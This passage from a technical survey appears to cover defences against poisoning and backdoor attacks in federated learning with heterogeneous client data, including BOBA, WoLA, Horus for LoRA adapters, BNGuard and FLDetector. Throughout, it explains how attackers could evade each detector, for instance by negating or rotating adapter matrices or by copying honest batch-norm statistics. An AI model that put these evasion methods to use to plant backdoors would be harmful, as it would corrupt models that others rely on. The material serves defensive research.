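Bao and He also tested BOBA on CIFAR-10 and on AG-News, a set of news articles on four topics, where 54 of 214 clients were malicious. The attackers sent large random vectors, sent the honest average with its sign flipped and multiplied by 10 or 20, or used the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Among the methods compared with BOBA, Multi-Krum had the best worst-case accuracy on all three datasets.

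| Setting | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | AG-News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 90.7% | 70.2% | 88.3% |
| BOBA, no attack | 90.5% | 69.6% | 88.3% |
| BOBA, worst of three attacks | 90.5% | 68.2% | 87.9% |
| Multi-Krum, worst of three attacks | 89.2% | 54.8% | 77.0% |
| Training on the server's examples only | 82.4% | 23.4% | 81.2% |

BOBA also treated the classes fairly evenly. With no attackers, Krum's accuracy on at least one class in each dataset was more than 80 percentage points lower than that of plain averaging. BOBA's largest drop was 4.5 points.

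Another experiment used spam emails, with 12 honest clients and 3 attackers. Under a sign-flipping attack, BOBA reached 93.0% accuracy. When the server skipped the check for impossible label mixes, accuracy fell to 39.4%, because attackers could send huge updates within the subspace. When the server kept the initial subspace from its own examples without refitting it, accuracy was 85.5%, about what it could achieve by training on those examples alone.

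BOBA can't detect an attacker that imitates an honest client with a false label mix, and none of the three attacks does this. Suppose honest clients have equal amounts of A and B on average, and 20 of 100 clients are attackers who send (1, 0, 0). The attackers then raise class A's weight in the average from 50% to 60%. The damage is limited but uneven. If the honest average for a rare disease is 1%, the same share of attackers can reduce its weight only to 0.8% but can raise it to 20.8%.

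Label flipping and backdoors might be easier to counter. The gradient from threes labelled as eights usually isn't a mixture of the honest class gradients, so part of it should lie outside the subspace, and the projection would remove that part. The same should apply to gradients from images with a backdoor trigger, though the part that remains may still do harm. Bao and He's main experiments cover neither attack.

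### Comparing clients with similar data

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) use estimated label distributions to decide which clients to compare. Unlike the similarly named BOBA, their method, *BoBa*, targets backdoors. The server estimates from each client's update whether the client has enough examples of each class, and records the results in a table of ones and zeros. It uses the signs in the final layer to do this, because only examples of a class can make the gradient for that class's weights negative.

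The server then puts clients with similar data into overlapping groups of similar size, with each client in about the same number of groups. Within each group, an existing detector designed for identically distributed data looks for suspicious updates, and the groups' results serve as votes on how far to trust each client. The server weights each client's update by combining these votes with the client's record from earlier rounds.

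Overlap makes arbitrary cluster boundaries less harmful, because a client loses only some of its votes to a single bad assignment. Wang and colleagues report that the method reduces the attack success rate below 0.1% while keeping accuracy high on ordinary inputs.

However, the server infers a client's data from the same update it is checking. An attacker can therefore shape its update to join a group where its other changes look normal, or one that contains its accomplices. This is harder when clients belong to several groups, but still possible. It is also harder if attackers can't see other clients' models, as Wang and colleagues assume.

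An honest client with a unique label mix may still be rejected. If groups must be of similar size, it has to share its groups with clients that hold other classes, and the detector is built for clients with similar data. The table of ones and zeros also hides differences in proportion. A client whose data is 90% class A looks the same as one whose data is 10% class A if both have enough examples of each class.

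### Removing the mix with a weighted loss

Erbani and colleagues change how clients train, so that honest updates no longer depend on the label mix. Their method, WoLA (Worker Label Alignment), gives all clients a common target distribution q over the classes. If client i has N examples and a share pᵢ(y) of them belong to class y, it minimises

(1/N) · Σ q(y)/pᵢ(y) · ℓ(x, y),

where ℓ(x, y) is the usual loss on an example x with label y, and the sum runs over all the client's examples. Classes that are rarer at the client than in the target count for more, and classes that are more common count for less. In the gradient, the factor pᵢ(c) from the class-mixture formula cancels, which leaves

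q(1)·μ(1) + q(2)·μ(2) + … + q(C)·μ(C)

for every honest client, apart from sampling noise. If q matches the label distribution of all honest data combined, the average gradient is the same as with the ordinary loss, so training still aims for the same model.

In the example with three parameters, let q be 50% for each class. The client whose examples are 90% class A multiplies the loss on its A examples by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and on its B examples by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Its update becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0), as does that of the client with the opposite mix. The attackers at (0.5, 0.5, 0.3) and (1, 0, 0) are now both outliers. BOBA cannot detect the one at (1, 0, 0), but it stands out here because an honest client with an unusual label mix no longer sends an unusual update.

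The effect on gradient dissimilarity, the spread of honest gradients around their mean, is large. The figures below are averages over five attacks, four robust aggregation rules and all of training, under strong skew (α = 0.3) with 4 of 17 clients malicious.

| Dataset | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.04 | 0.16 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 13.47 | 1.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.14 | 1.23 |
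| Purchase100 (shopping records, 100 classes) | 2.84 | 0.12 |

WoLA makes honest updates similar enough for existing rules to work, but doesn't reject any clients itself. Erbani and colleagues also combined it with nearest-neighbour mixing. The table below shows accuracy averaged over training, with 6 of 17 clients malicious and the same skew. The last column covers attackers who also lie about their labels.

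| Dataset | Mixing alone | WoLA alone | WoLA and mixing | WoLA and mixing, with lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 67.5% | 88.9% | 90.0% | 89.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 54.2% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 32.5% | 38.9% | 49.0% | 42.7% |
| Purchase100 | 28.9% | 43.6% | 52.6% | 45.7% |

The advantage depends on the number of attackers. With only two attackers, WoLA was usually about as accurate as the best competing method or slightly less accurate. These experiments measure accuracy and gradient dissimilarity, so they don't show how often a detector would wrongly reject an honest client that uses the weighted loss.

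### Lies about labels

The clients need a common target before training starts. It might come from national statistics, or from an agreement to give certain classes, such as rare diseases, more weight. Otherwise, clients can report their label proportions to the server, but malicious clients can lie about theirs.

A false report can distort the training target for every client, but it doesn't help an attacker disguise its own update, since each client computes its own weights. Erbani and colleagues prove that the most damaging false report is to claim that all of a client's data belongs to the class that is rarest overall. If 6 of 17 clients did this and the server averaged the reports, that class would get at least 35% of the weight. Honest clients would still agree with each other, but they would train towards the wrong target and depend heavily on a few examples.

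To limit the damage from false reports, the server takes the geometric median of the reports, which always gives a valid distribution and doesn't exclude honest clients with unusual data. On MNIST with six attackers, false reports lowered performance by only 0.2 points when the server also used mixing. On the other datasets, they lowered it by 4.6 to 6.9 points, though the method still performed much better than mixing alone.

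When eight clients, almost half of the total, were attackers, the lies did much more harm. Average accuracy with WoLA and mixing fell from 64.6% to 48.7% on MNIST and from 34.2% to 21.3% on CIFAR-10. Mixing alone reached 22.5% on CIFAR-10, so the weighted loss no longer helped there.

### Missing classes and too few examples

If a client has no examples of a class, its update lacks that class's gradient, and reweighting can't restore it. Erbani and colleagues regard missing classes as harmless because the undefined weight q(y)/0 never appears in the sum. In the example, however, a client with only class A sends 0.5 · (1, 0, 0) = (0.5, 0, 0), which is 0.5 from the other honest clients' updates and farther from them than the attacker's update at (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). An attacker can also send (0.5, 0, 0) and pose as a client that has no examples of B.

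A different problem arises when a client has very few examples of a class, because each one gets a large weight. Suppose a client has 1,000 images, one of which belongs to a class with a target share of 10%. Its weight is 0.1/0.001 = 100, so this single image supplies a tenth of the full gradient, even if it is blurred or mislabelled. In practice, clients compute each gradient from a random batch. A batch of 128 usually doesn't include the image, but when it does, the image has a weight of 100/128 = 0.78 instead of the intended 0.1.

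The experiments fit this explanation. On Fashion-MNIST, larger batches improved WoLA's accuracy at every level of skew. Stronger momentum, which averages gradients over many steps, also improved it up to a point. Purchase100 has 100 classes, so under strong skew many clients must have few or no examples of some classes. With two attackers and α = 0.3, WoLA reached 63.2% on Purchase100, compared with 69.6% for nearest-neighbour mixing with the ordinary loss.

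### Correcting local training without labels

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FL-OA*, try to make honest updates more alike without using label proportions. Each client keeps a memory m of the direction in which its own data usually pull the model. Let W be the shared model, w the client's local model, η the step size, and a and b two constants. In each local step, the client does the following:

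1. It computes the gradient g₁ at w on a batch of its data.
2. It takes a trial step uphill to w + ηg₁ and computes the gradient g₂ there on the same batch.
3. It blends the two into g = (1 − b)·g₁ + b·g₂.
4. It moves from w to w − η·(g − m + (w − W)/a).

The uphill step steers training towards flat regions, where small changes to the parameters hardly affect the loss. Zhang and colleagues expect clients to agree more in these regions. Subtracting m cancels the client's usual pull on its local model, and the last term draws that model back towards the shared one. After its final step, the client replaces m with m − (w − W)/a and sends w − W − a·m, using the new m.

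The correction makes local models agree, but the update formula adds back each client's pull toward its own optimum. Suppose there is one parameter x and two honest clients with losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2. The best shared model is x = 0, where the gradients are −1 and 1. If we leave out the uphill step for simplicity, the clients' memories are also −1 and 1 once training has settled there, so the correction cancels each gradient exactly and both local models stay at 0. Yet the clients send updates a and −a, which point in opposite directions, so a detector that compares directions would still find that the two honest clients disagree completely.

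FL-OA therefore depends heavily on its second component, an audit by another organisation that holds clean data. The auditor trains on these data as the clients do and uses its own update as a reference. It keeps only the most important parameters of each client's update, scores the client against the reference, and sends the score to the main server, which uses it to weight the client's update. This removes the need for an honest majority, and Zhang and colleagues report that FL-OA outperforms existing defences. But the auditor's data have their own label mix, so honest clients with a different mix may still score badly. The memory can also be out of date, because the server selects only some clients in each round.

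### When clients differ in more than their label mix

Every method that uses class proportions assumes that a class looks the same on every client. Suppose the honest client with 90% of class A has unusual handwriting, so its gradient for that class is (1, 0, 0.3) instead of (1, 0, 0). Its update is then (0.9, 0.1, 0.27), almost as far from the line as the attacker at 0.3. BOBA's projection would erase the third coordinate, and with it whatever the model could learn from this handwriting. With WoLA the update would be (0.5, 0.5, 0.15), so the honest client would still deviate by half as much as the attacker.

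Bao and He point out that their theory also works for other shared components, such as combinations of class and style. Ten digits in five handwriting styles would give 50 components. The server would need examples of each component, and the honest clients holding each one would have to outnumber the attackers.

Long local training also makes the formula inaccurate. Suppose a model has one parameter w, class A has loss (w − 1)²/2 and class B has loss 4(w + 1)²/2. All clients start from w = 0. After a single step, the update of a client with equal shares of A and B lies exactly halfway between those of clients with only one class. If clients instead train to completion, the one-class clients end at 1 and −1, but the balanced client ends at −0.6. A server that applies the mixture formula would estimate that only 20% of the balanced client's data is class A.

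Reweighting should cope better with long local training. When every client has enough examples of every class, the weighted loss is nearly the same function for all clients, so honest clients should follow similar paths for many steps. Erbani and colleagues tested reweighting with one gradient step per round, so their results don't show how quickly sampling noise would make the paths diverge.

The number of classes sets another limit. A subspace of C − 1 dimensions can pass through any C points, so if there are at least as many classes as clients, every update fits perfectly, including malicious ones. BOBA's guarantee requires n − 2f to be at least C, so with 17 clients and ten classes, it fails when f = 4. A language model that chooses the next word from tens of thousands has far too many classes if each word counts as one, and a model that predicts a quantity, such as the length of a hospital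 stay, has no classes.

Class proportions can also be sensitive. A hospital's label mix may reveal how many of its patients have a certain disease. BOBA and BoBa work by extracting information about the label mix from ordinary updates. WoLA's updates reveal less, because honest clients with different mixes send nearly the same vector. If the target comes from public statistics, clients don't have to disclose their proportions.

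If the target has to come from the clients' own reports, privacy conflicts with robustness. Erbani and colleagues assume a trusted server and suggest secure aggregation where that assumption is unacceptable. But computing the geometric median, which protects against false reports, requires the individual values that ordinary secure aggregation hides. Clients would need a more complex protocol to keep their proportions private and still limit the effect of false reports.

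## The case for separating shared parameters from client-specific ones

Methods that rely on class proportions fail when clients differ in other ways, such as handwriting or equipment. A broader approach is to divide the model's parameters. Some may learn features common to all clients, such as edges in images, while others adapt to each client's data. A server could then compute its statistic on the shared parameters, which should differ less between honest clients, although it would detect only attacks that change those parameters.

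### Low-rank adapters

Horus, a defence from the INFOCOM 2026 networking conference, applies this idea to low-rank adapters (LoRA), a cheap way of adapting a large model. The client freezes a layer's weight matrix, trains two thin matrices A and B, and adds their product to the frozen weights:

weight change = BA.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. With a rank-8 adapter, A is 8 × 1,000 and B is 1,000 × 8, so the client trains and sends only 16,000 numbers. A reduces the layer's input to eight features, and B turns these into a correction to the output.

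Horus's developers found that A varies much less than B when clients' data differ. *CF-LoRA* (2026) describes the same pattern for 12 clients that started from identical adapters and trained for four epochs. Their A matrices stayed fairly similar, while their B matrices became less similar as label skew increased. In *Adaptive LoRA Experts Allocation and Selection for Federated Fine-Tuning* (2025), two clients learned to judge the sentiment of film reviews and two learned whether a sentence answers a question. Clients with the same task had similar B matrices, but similarity between clients' A matrices was not consistently related to task.

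These results suggest that A nearly meets the invariance requirement. However, Horus's developers also found that A was more stable than B under attack, which is a disadvantage in a detector. A matrix that changes little with a client's task may also change little when the client's data is poisoned.

### Horus's poisoning score

Horus scores each client by the singular values of A, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. An adapter of rank r has r of them, s₁ to s_r in decreasing order. The score combines two summaries:

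- **Spectral entropy** is −Σ pᵢ·ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is sᵢ divided by the sum of all singular values. It is highest when they are all equal.
- **Top-k energy** is the share of the total that belongs to the k largest values, usually computed with their squares. Horus uses k = 5.

The table compares two rank-5 adapters. It uses k = 1 because k = 5 would include all five values, which always hold 100% of the energy.

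| Singular values | Shares pᵢ | Entropy | Top-1 energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, then 0.125 four times | 1.386 | 80% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.2 five times | 1.609 | 20% |

For each summary, the server measures how far the client's value is above or below the round's average. The client's score is the sum of the two deviations, weighted by λ and 1 − λ. Horus's developers expect some attacks to concentrate A in a few directions, which raises the energy and lowers the entropy, and others to spread it out. The server rejects clients whose scores are above a chosen percentile for the round, such as the 95th. It then averages the remaining adapters, giving more weight to those whose main direction matches that of the previous shared adapter.

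### How Horus performed

Horus was tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST with six attacks and three levels of label skew. Ten clients took part in each round, two of them malicious. Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of the 54 combinations. Its average lead over the best of eight robust methods was 2.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

The comparison may be unfair to the other methods. Clients used two kinds of network, while rules such as Krum and the median require every client to use the same one. The developers had to pad the clients' models with zeros to apply these rules.

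Another experiment varied which matrices the score uses, on CIFAR-10 under an attack designed to get past robust rules.

| Score computed on | Accuracy on all clients' classes | Accuracy on the client's own data |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 48.4% | 71.0% |
| B only | 37.6% | 63.4% |
| A and B | 39.8% | 65.7% |

This is the best evidence that the choice of matrix matters. The developers say that B is too sensitive to harmless differences, so the server rejects too many honest clients. But a percentile threshold rejects the same number of clients whichever matrix it uses, so a score based on B can make the server reject the wrong clients but can't increase the total number rejected.

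The percentile rule also fixes how many clients the server rejects. With ten clients and the 95th percentile, it rejects exactly one per round, barring ties. If there are two attackers, at least one gets through, and if there are none, the server rejects an honest client. The experiments may have used a different percentile, but the results don't include false positive or miss rates.

Horus's developers also did not test a version without any filter, so it is unclear how much the score contributes. They found that combining only the first and last layers of full models, rather than all layers, raised accuracy by 12.9 points. This gain is several times Horus's lead over other methods, so much of that lead may come from sharing less of the model.

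The best weight λ also depended on the attack. It was 0.7 for attacks that concentrate the changes in a few directions and 0.3 for those that spread them out. The server's operator doesn't know in advance which kind to expect, but Horus outperformed the other methods at every weight tested.

### Attacks that leave the score unchanged

Negating A leaves its singular values unchanged, and multiplying it by a constant scales them all by the same factor, so neither affects the entropy or the energy. An attacker can therefore reverse its weight change by sending −A with the original B, or make it ten times larger by sending 10A. The weighting step doesn't help against a reversal because it uses the absolute value of the cosine between main directions. The six attacks in the tests don't include plain sign flipping.

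Rotating A doesn't change its singular values either, so an attacker can make the adapter respond to entirely different input features while A's spectrum still looks like an honest client's. More simply, the attacker can keep the A that the server sent and train only B on poisoned data. A will then usually look ordinary because the attack is in B. Horus's weighting step uses B only to find which combination of A's features B uses most, and doesn't check how B changes the output.

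Scores are also comparable only between adapters of equal rank, because the maximum entropy at rank r is ln r. In the table above, the uneven adapter of rank 5 has an entropy of 1.386, the same as a perfectly even adapter of rank 4. Dividing by ln r would equalise the maximum, but entropy also depends on the layer's width. Random matrices with 8 rows have an entropy of about 2.08 with 1,000 columns, but about 2.04 with 27, the number of inputs to a 3×3 colour filter. Honest clients with an unusual network could therefore stand out before any training.

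### Where A's steadiness comes from

Clients usually start with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so that the adapter has no effect at first. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's full weight matrix. The gradients for the two adapter matrices are then

- for B: G·Aᵀ
- for A: Bᵀ·G.

A receives no gradient while B is zero. After one step B is still small, so A changes slowly. Clients that start from the same A will therefore have similar A matrices for a while, even if their data have nothing in common.

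Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, tested this by training a seven-billion-parameter language model on classification and on summarisation. When both runs started from the same A, their final A matrices were very similar despite the different tasks. When the starting points differed, even two runs on the same task produced A matrices with little similarity. A changed very little during training, and B accounted for most of the change in direction.

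*What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (Du, He and Feng, 2026) found the same with a smaller language model and label skew. When clients started from independent A matrices, the agreement between their A matrices fell almost to the level of random matrices. The changes clients made to A agreed only weakly, whether or not the clients had started from the same A.

*Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) provides some evidence on the other side, showing that clients' A matrices move away from their starting values. But this doesn't show that honest clients move them in the same way.

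In Horus's tests, clients first trained for ten epochs on their own data, and the attacks began in round 20, so B was no longer zero by then. However, every client starts each round from the same average A, which the server sends out, and trains for only one epoch.

Horus could remain stable even with independent starting points, because it compares singular values rather than matrices. All large random matrices of the same shape have similar singular values. If A has 8 rows and 1,000 columns of random numbers, its singular values lie within about 9% of their centre, whatever the client's data. The published algorithm scores all of A, not its change during the round. If the largest singular value of that change is 1% of A's largest, each singular value of A can move by at most 1% of A's largest. The score would then be steady for honest clients, but it would hardly respond to attacks either.

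### Measuring the adapter's effect

Du and colleagues also point out that A and B are not unique. For any invertible matrix R, the pair BR and R⁻¹A gives the same weight change as B and A. So two clients can make the same change to the model even if their A matrices have different singular values.

They propose comparing the adapter's effect on its inputs instead. They compute G = BA·Σ^(1/2), where h is the layer's input and Σ is the average of h·hᵀ over a client's data. Here G describes the adapter's effect and is not a gradient. It depends on A and B only through their product, and its leading direction is the combination of inputs on which the adapter has the greatest effect. This direction was similar across clients even when they started from different adapters. It was also more similar between clients with the same task but different kinds of review than between clients with different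 tasks but the same kind of review.

This is a better candidate for something honest clients really learn in common, but Du and colleagues designed it to improve training and did not test it against attackers. Only the client can compute Σ, so a malicious client can lie about it. A client can also reverse the adapter's effect by negating B, which leaves the leading direction unchanged.

*Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) avoids the ambiguity in another way. If honest clients have different B matrices but share one A, the difference between the weight changes of clients j and k is (Bⱼ − Bₖ)·A, which lies in the subspace spanned by the rows of A. A client counts as contaminated if its differences from other clients fall outside this subspace. Heterogeneity helps because the honest B matrices must differ enough to reveal the whole subspace. But an attacker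 that keeps the shared A and attacks only through B stays inside the subspace.

### Keeping the coordinates on which clients agree

The division into shared and client-specific parameters need not be fixed in advance. In *Invariant Aggregator for Defending against Federated Backdoor Attacks*, Wang, Koyejo and colleagues (2022) use the clients' updates to decide in each round whether each parameter is shared or client-specific.

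The method is designed for backdoors that change only a few parameters, which a statistic of the whole update vector can easily miss. In one malicious update to ResNet-18, only 747 of about 11.7 million entries were larger than 0.01 in absolute value. When the attacker kept its 1,000 largest entries and copied the rest from an honest client's update, the cosine between the two updates was 0.983, but the attack lost less than 4% of its effect on the backdoor loss.

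For each parameter, the server does the following:

1. It averages the signs of the clients' values, counting +1, −1 or 0 for each, and takes the absolute value of the result.
2. If this agreement does not exceed a threshold τ, it leaves the parameter unchanged.
3. Otherwise it applies the trimmed mean, dropping a fraction α of the values at each end. (This α is not the Dirichlet parameter.)

With 20 clients and τ = 0.2, a 13–7 split gives an agreement of 0.3 and passes, while an 11–9 split gives 0.1 and fails. With α = 0.25, the server then drops the five largest and five smallest values.

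The theory considers a parameter that all honest clients would move in one direction and attackers would move in the opposite direction. Sampling noise reverses the sign of each honest value with probability at most p. Suppose 4 of 20 clients are malicious and α = 0.25. With the trimmed mean alone, the attackers may succeed once 2 of the 16 honest values have the wrong sign. If the server also requires an agreement of 1 − 2α = 0.5, as in the theorem, they need 12 honest values with the wrong sign.

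The published formulas for these probabilities can't be right, because at p = 0 the guaranteed chance of success is 2. They leave out the number of ways to choose which clients' signs flip. With the usual binomial formula, independent noise and p = 0.1, the bound on the attackers' chance of success is about 49% for the trimmed mean alone and about one in a billion with the sign rule. The argument therefore still holds, but only for parameters on which honest clients would agree without noise. Label skew breaks this condition whenever the honest class gradients conflict.

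Wang and colleagues tested the method with 100 clients against a backdoor that uses rare inputs. The share of malicious clients was 20% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on a sentiment task using Twitter messages.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | Twitter accuracy | Twitter attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 67.9% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 44.0% |
| Trimmed mean only | 68.7% | 51.2% | 72.8% | 64.0% |
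| Sign agreement only | 67.2% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 49.3% |
| Both | 67.7% | 0.1% | 68.7% | 29.6% |

The two parts worked far better together than alone. Without the trimmed mean, a single huge value can still determine the result where most signs agree. The weaker result on Twitter may reflect a lack of common structure. Wang and colleagues suggest that images of an object share features such as shape, while the sentiment of a message depends on the whole sentence.

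On CIFAR-10, attack success stayed at or below 0.1% as the Dirichlet parameter fell from 1 to 0.2, while accuracy fell from 69.6% to 63.2%. Without results for plain averaging at each level, it is unclear how much of the accuracy loss comes from the defence.

The rule can badly damage knowledge that only a few honest clients hold. Suppose only 3 of 20 hospitals treat a certain disease. In the final layer, patients with other diseases push the weights for this disease down, so updates from 17 hospitals lower these weights and updates from 3 raise them. The agreement is 0.7, which passes the threshold, and the trimmed mean then discards the values from all 3 hospitals that treat the disease. The server therefore trains the model never to diagnose it. Average accuracy, the measure used in these tests, would hardly fall.

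### Two views of batch-normalisation statistics

Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of their input to a standard mean and variance. During training, each layer keeps a running average of its input's means and variances. Each client sends these averages as part of its model, and they directly reflect the client's inputs.

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, treat a shift in these statistics as a sign of attack. They study attackers who replace 30% of their data with unrelated images, such as handwritten digits in a task about animals and vehicles, and give all of those images the same label. Any such image then triggers the backdoor. To avoid detection, each attacker trains an honest model on its clean data and keeps the malicious model close to the honest one in distance and direction.

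The BNGuard detector takes the running means and variances from the first batch-normalisation layer. It computes the mean and variance of each set across channels, which gives four numbers per client. K-means splits the clients into two groups by these numbers, and the server accepts the larger group.

The choice of layer is crucial. The figures below are averages over three settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each with 20% malicious clients. Two of the settings have label skew.

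| Layers used | Honest clients rejected | Malicious clients accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| Middle | 33.2% | 51.6% |
| Last | 26.5% | 54.9% |
| All | 27.3% | 53.3% |

Both error rates are very low with the first layer, while the other choices are not much better than guessing. Even under extreme label skew on CIFAR-10 (α = 0.1), attack success was 8.7% with BNGuard and between 84% and 99% with four other defences. This is probably because early layers respond to colours and edges, which vary little with the mix of classes.

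But the statistics vary when clients' inputs differ. If one hospital's scanner produces images with 20% more contrast, the variance entering the first normalisation layer rises by 44%, provided the layer before it only computes weighted sums. Li, Jiang and colleagues proposed FedBN for this case in 2021. Each client keeps its own batch-normalisation layers, so that those layers can adapt to local equipment, and shares the rest of the model.

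BNGuard thus treats the same shift as evidence of an attack that FedBN treats as a normal difference between clients. Which interpretation is right depends on the honest population. BNGuard's tests of heterogeneity vary only the label mix, so they don't show how it treats an honest client with an unusual camera. The two methods are also incompatible, since a FedBN server never receives the statistics that BNGuard needs. BNGuard's clustering step, like MANDERA's, rejects some clients even when all are honest.

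The detector detects only attacks that change the inputs enough. A client that flips labels trains on the same images as an honest client, so its first-layer statistics should hardly change. An attacker who knows about BNGuard could also replace the running statistics of the backdoored model with those of the honest model it has already trained, leaving the backdoor in the other parameters. Xu and colleagues assume that attackers don't know which defence the server uses.

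### Keeping the classifier local

*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) divides the model to contain attacks rather than detect them. Clients share the feature extractor, which turns an input into features, but each keeps its own classifier, the final part of the model, which turns those features into a label. The server averages all the clients' extractors.

The idea came from an experiment in which one clean and one backdoored network were trained on MNIST and their classifiers were swapped. With the backdoored classifier, the attack succeeded every time, even with the clean extractor. With the clean classifier, only 10% of triggered images received the attacker's label, even with the backdoored extractor.

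FL-PLAS doesn't need an honest majority. The table shows how often backdoors worked on honest clients' models when 90% of clients were malicious and the data were skewed (α = 0.2).

| Data and backdoor | Plain averaging | FL-PLAS |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small trigger | 100% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, small trigger | 35% | 5% |
| CIFAR-100, small trigger | 49% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10, green cars labelled as birds | 46% | 0.4% |
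| CIFAR-10, rare aircraft images | 84% | 47% |

Under the trigger attack, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 76%, compared with 79% without an attack. But the rare-image backdoor still worked almost half the time, so a shared extractor can transmit some attacks. The position of the split matters too. On CIFAR-10, sharing 12 layers instead of 11 raised backdoor success from 11% to 37% but improved accuracy by only 0.4 points.

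This division conflicts with Horus, which shares adapters for the first layer and the classifier because its developers consider those layers the most stable. Zhang and colleagues keep the classifier private because that is where they find the backdoor. Research on label skew also suggests that the final layers differ most between honest clients. The classifier may therefore be a good place to look for attacks, but its updates may vary too much between honest clients to provide an invariant statistic.

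Keeping the classifier local also limits what clients can learn from each other. This affects small networks more, because the classifier makes up a larger part of the model. A hospital that has never seen a disease can receive features that help recognise it, but has no examples to train its own classifier to diagnose it.

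## The case for comparing a client with its own past or testing what its model does

A hospital with rare patients may send updates that look unusual in every round, whichever parameters the server examines. But if its patients stay much the same, each update should resemble the hospital's earlier ones. The server can therefore compare each client's updates with its past ones, which cancels out stable differences between clients. Alternatively, it can test how the submitted model behaves, for example by running it on known inputs, instead of examining its parameters.

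### Predicting the next update

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, predict each client's gradient from the one it sent in the previous round:

predicted update = previous update + H·(w − w′).

Here w is the current shared model, w′ is the previous one, and H is a matrix that describes curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. The prediction is exact for an honest client if H is the average curvature of that client's own loss between the two models. The server can't calculate this, so it estimates a single H for all clients from the last ten rounds of combined updates. It then does the following:

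1. It measures the distance between each client's predicted and actual updates, and divides it by the sum of these distances over all clients.
2. It averages the result over ten rounds to get the client's suspicion score.
3. It uses a statistical test, the gap statistic, to check whether the scores form more than one group.
4. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups with K-means, removes the group with the higher scores, and restarts training.

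Unlike MANDERA and BNGuard, FLDetector can therefore keep every client when the scores form a single group.

The two honest clients from the FL-OA example, with losses (x − 1)²/2 and (x + 1)²/2, both have a curvature of 1. The table shows what happens when the shared model moves from 0 to 0.2. Because the curvature is 1, the server predicts that every gradient will rise by 0.2. The two sign flippers have the same data as the first honest client.

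| Client | Gradient sent at 0 | Predicted at 0.2 | Sent at 0.2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, best model at 1 | −1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Honest, best model at −1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Starts flipping signs at 0.2 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Flips signs in both rounds | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Trains on false data, best model at 5 | −5 | −4.8 | −4.8 | 0 |

The honest clients send opposite gradients, yet both predictions are exact. The client that starts flipping signs stands out clearly, but one that has always flipped them has a much smaller error. The last attacker has no error, because it trains correctly on data that never change. Comparing a client with its past removes whatever stays constant, including a constant attack, so a steady label flipper can be as predictable as an honest client.

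Zhang and colleagues prove that clients that flip the signs of their updates have higher expected scores than honest clients if the data are identically distributed, the server uses plain averaging, and the learning rate is small enough. However, in the proof they flip only the current update and treat the previous one as honest, so it covers only the round in which a client starts flipping signs, while the theorem is about clients that do so in every round. For those clients, the error is larger than an honest client's only if the estimated change in the gradient points within 90 degrees of the actual change.

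Label skew can still affect the score through the curvature. If the second honest client's loss were 4(x + 1)²/2, its curvature would be 4. With a shared estimate of 2.5, the server would mispredict both honest clients by 0.3. These errors shrink as the shared model takes smaller steps, but sampling noise doesn't. If clients use random batches, the comparison includes noise from both the current update and the previous one, which doubles the variance.

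### How FLDetector performed

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tested 100 clients with moderate skew, 28 of them malicious. The "attack on accuracy" below is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, and the other three attacks plant backdoors.

| Attack | Averaging: honest rejected | Averaging: malicious missed | Median: honest rejected | Median: malicious missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on accuracy | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
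| Scaled backdoor | 11% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Distributed backdoor | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| "A Little Is Enough" | 14% | 36% | 15% | 7% |

Detection works better with the median than with plain averaging because the server estimates curvature from the combined updates, which attackers can distort more under averaging. False positives are serious here because the server permanently removes the clients it flags. In the last row, it would lose about one in seven honest clients under either rule.

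A test with 300 clients from FEMNIST gives better evidence of invariance because these clients differ naturally. With median aggregation, FLDetector made no mistakes under any of the four attacks. With averaging, it caught every attacker but also rejected up to 20% of honest clients.

The scaled backdoor is weaker evidence for the method, because the attackers multiplied their updates by 100, which made them easy to detect by length alone. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, a simpler version that used only update lengths correctly classified between 96% and 100% of clients, compared with between 88% and 100% for FLDetector. Length was much less useful for detecting the attack on accuracy, and the prediction improved detection substantially there.

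When the server left out the curvature term and predicted that each client would repeat its last update, the false positive rate reached 98% in some tests. Accuracy also fell once the skew passed a level that depended on the attack.

Later work is less favourable to FLDetector. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) reports that it often failed to identify malicious clients during training, and attributes this to heterogeneous data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that existing detectors, including FLDetector, often reject honest clients, especially when some attackers plant backdoors and others try to reduce accuracy. Both papers propose alternatives, which is a reason to stress the weaknesses of older methods.

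### FLTracer's two tests for backdoors

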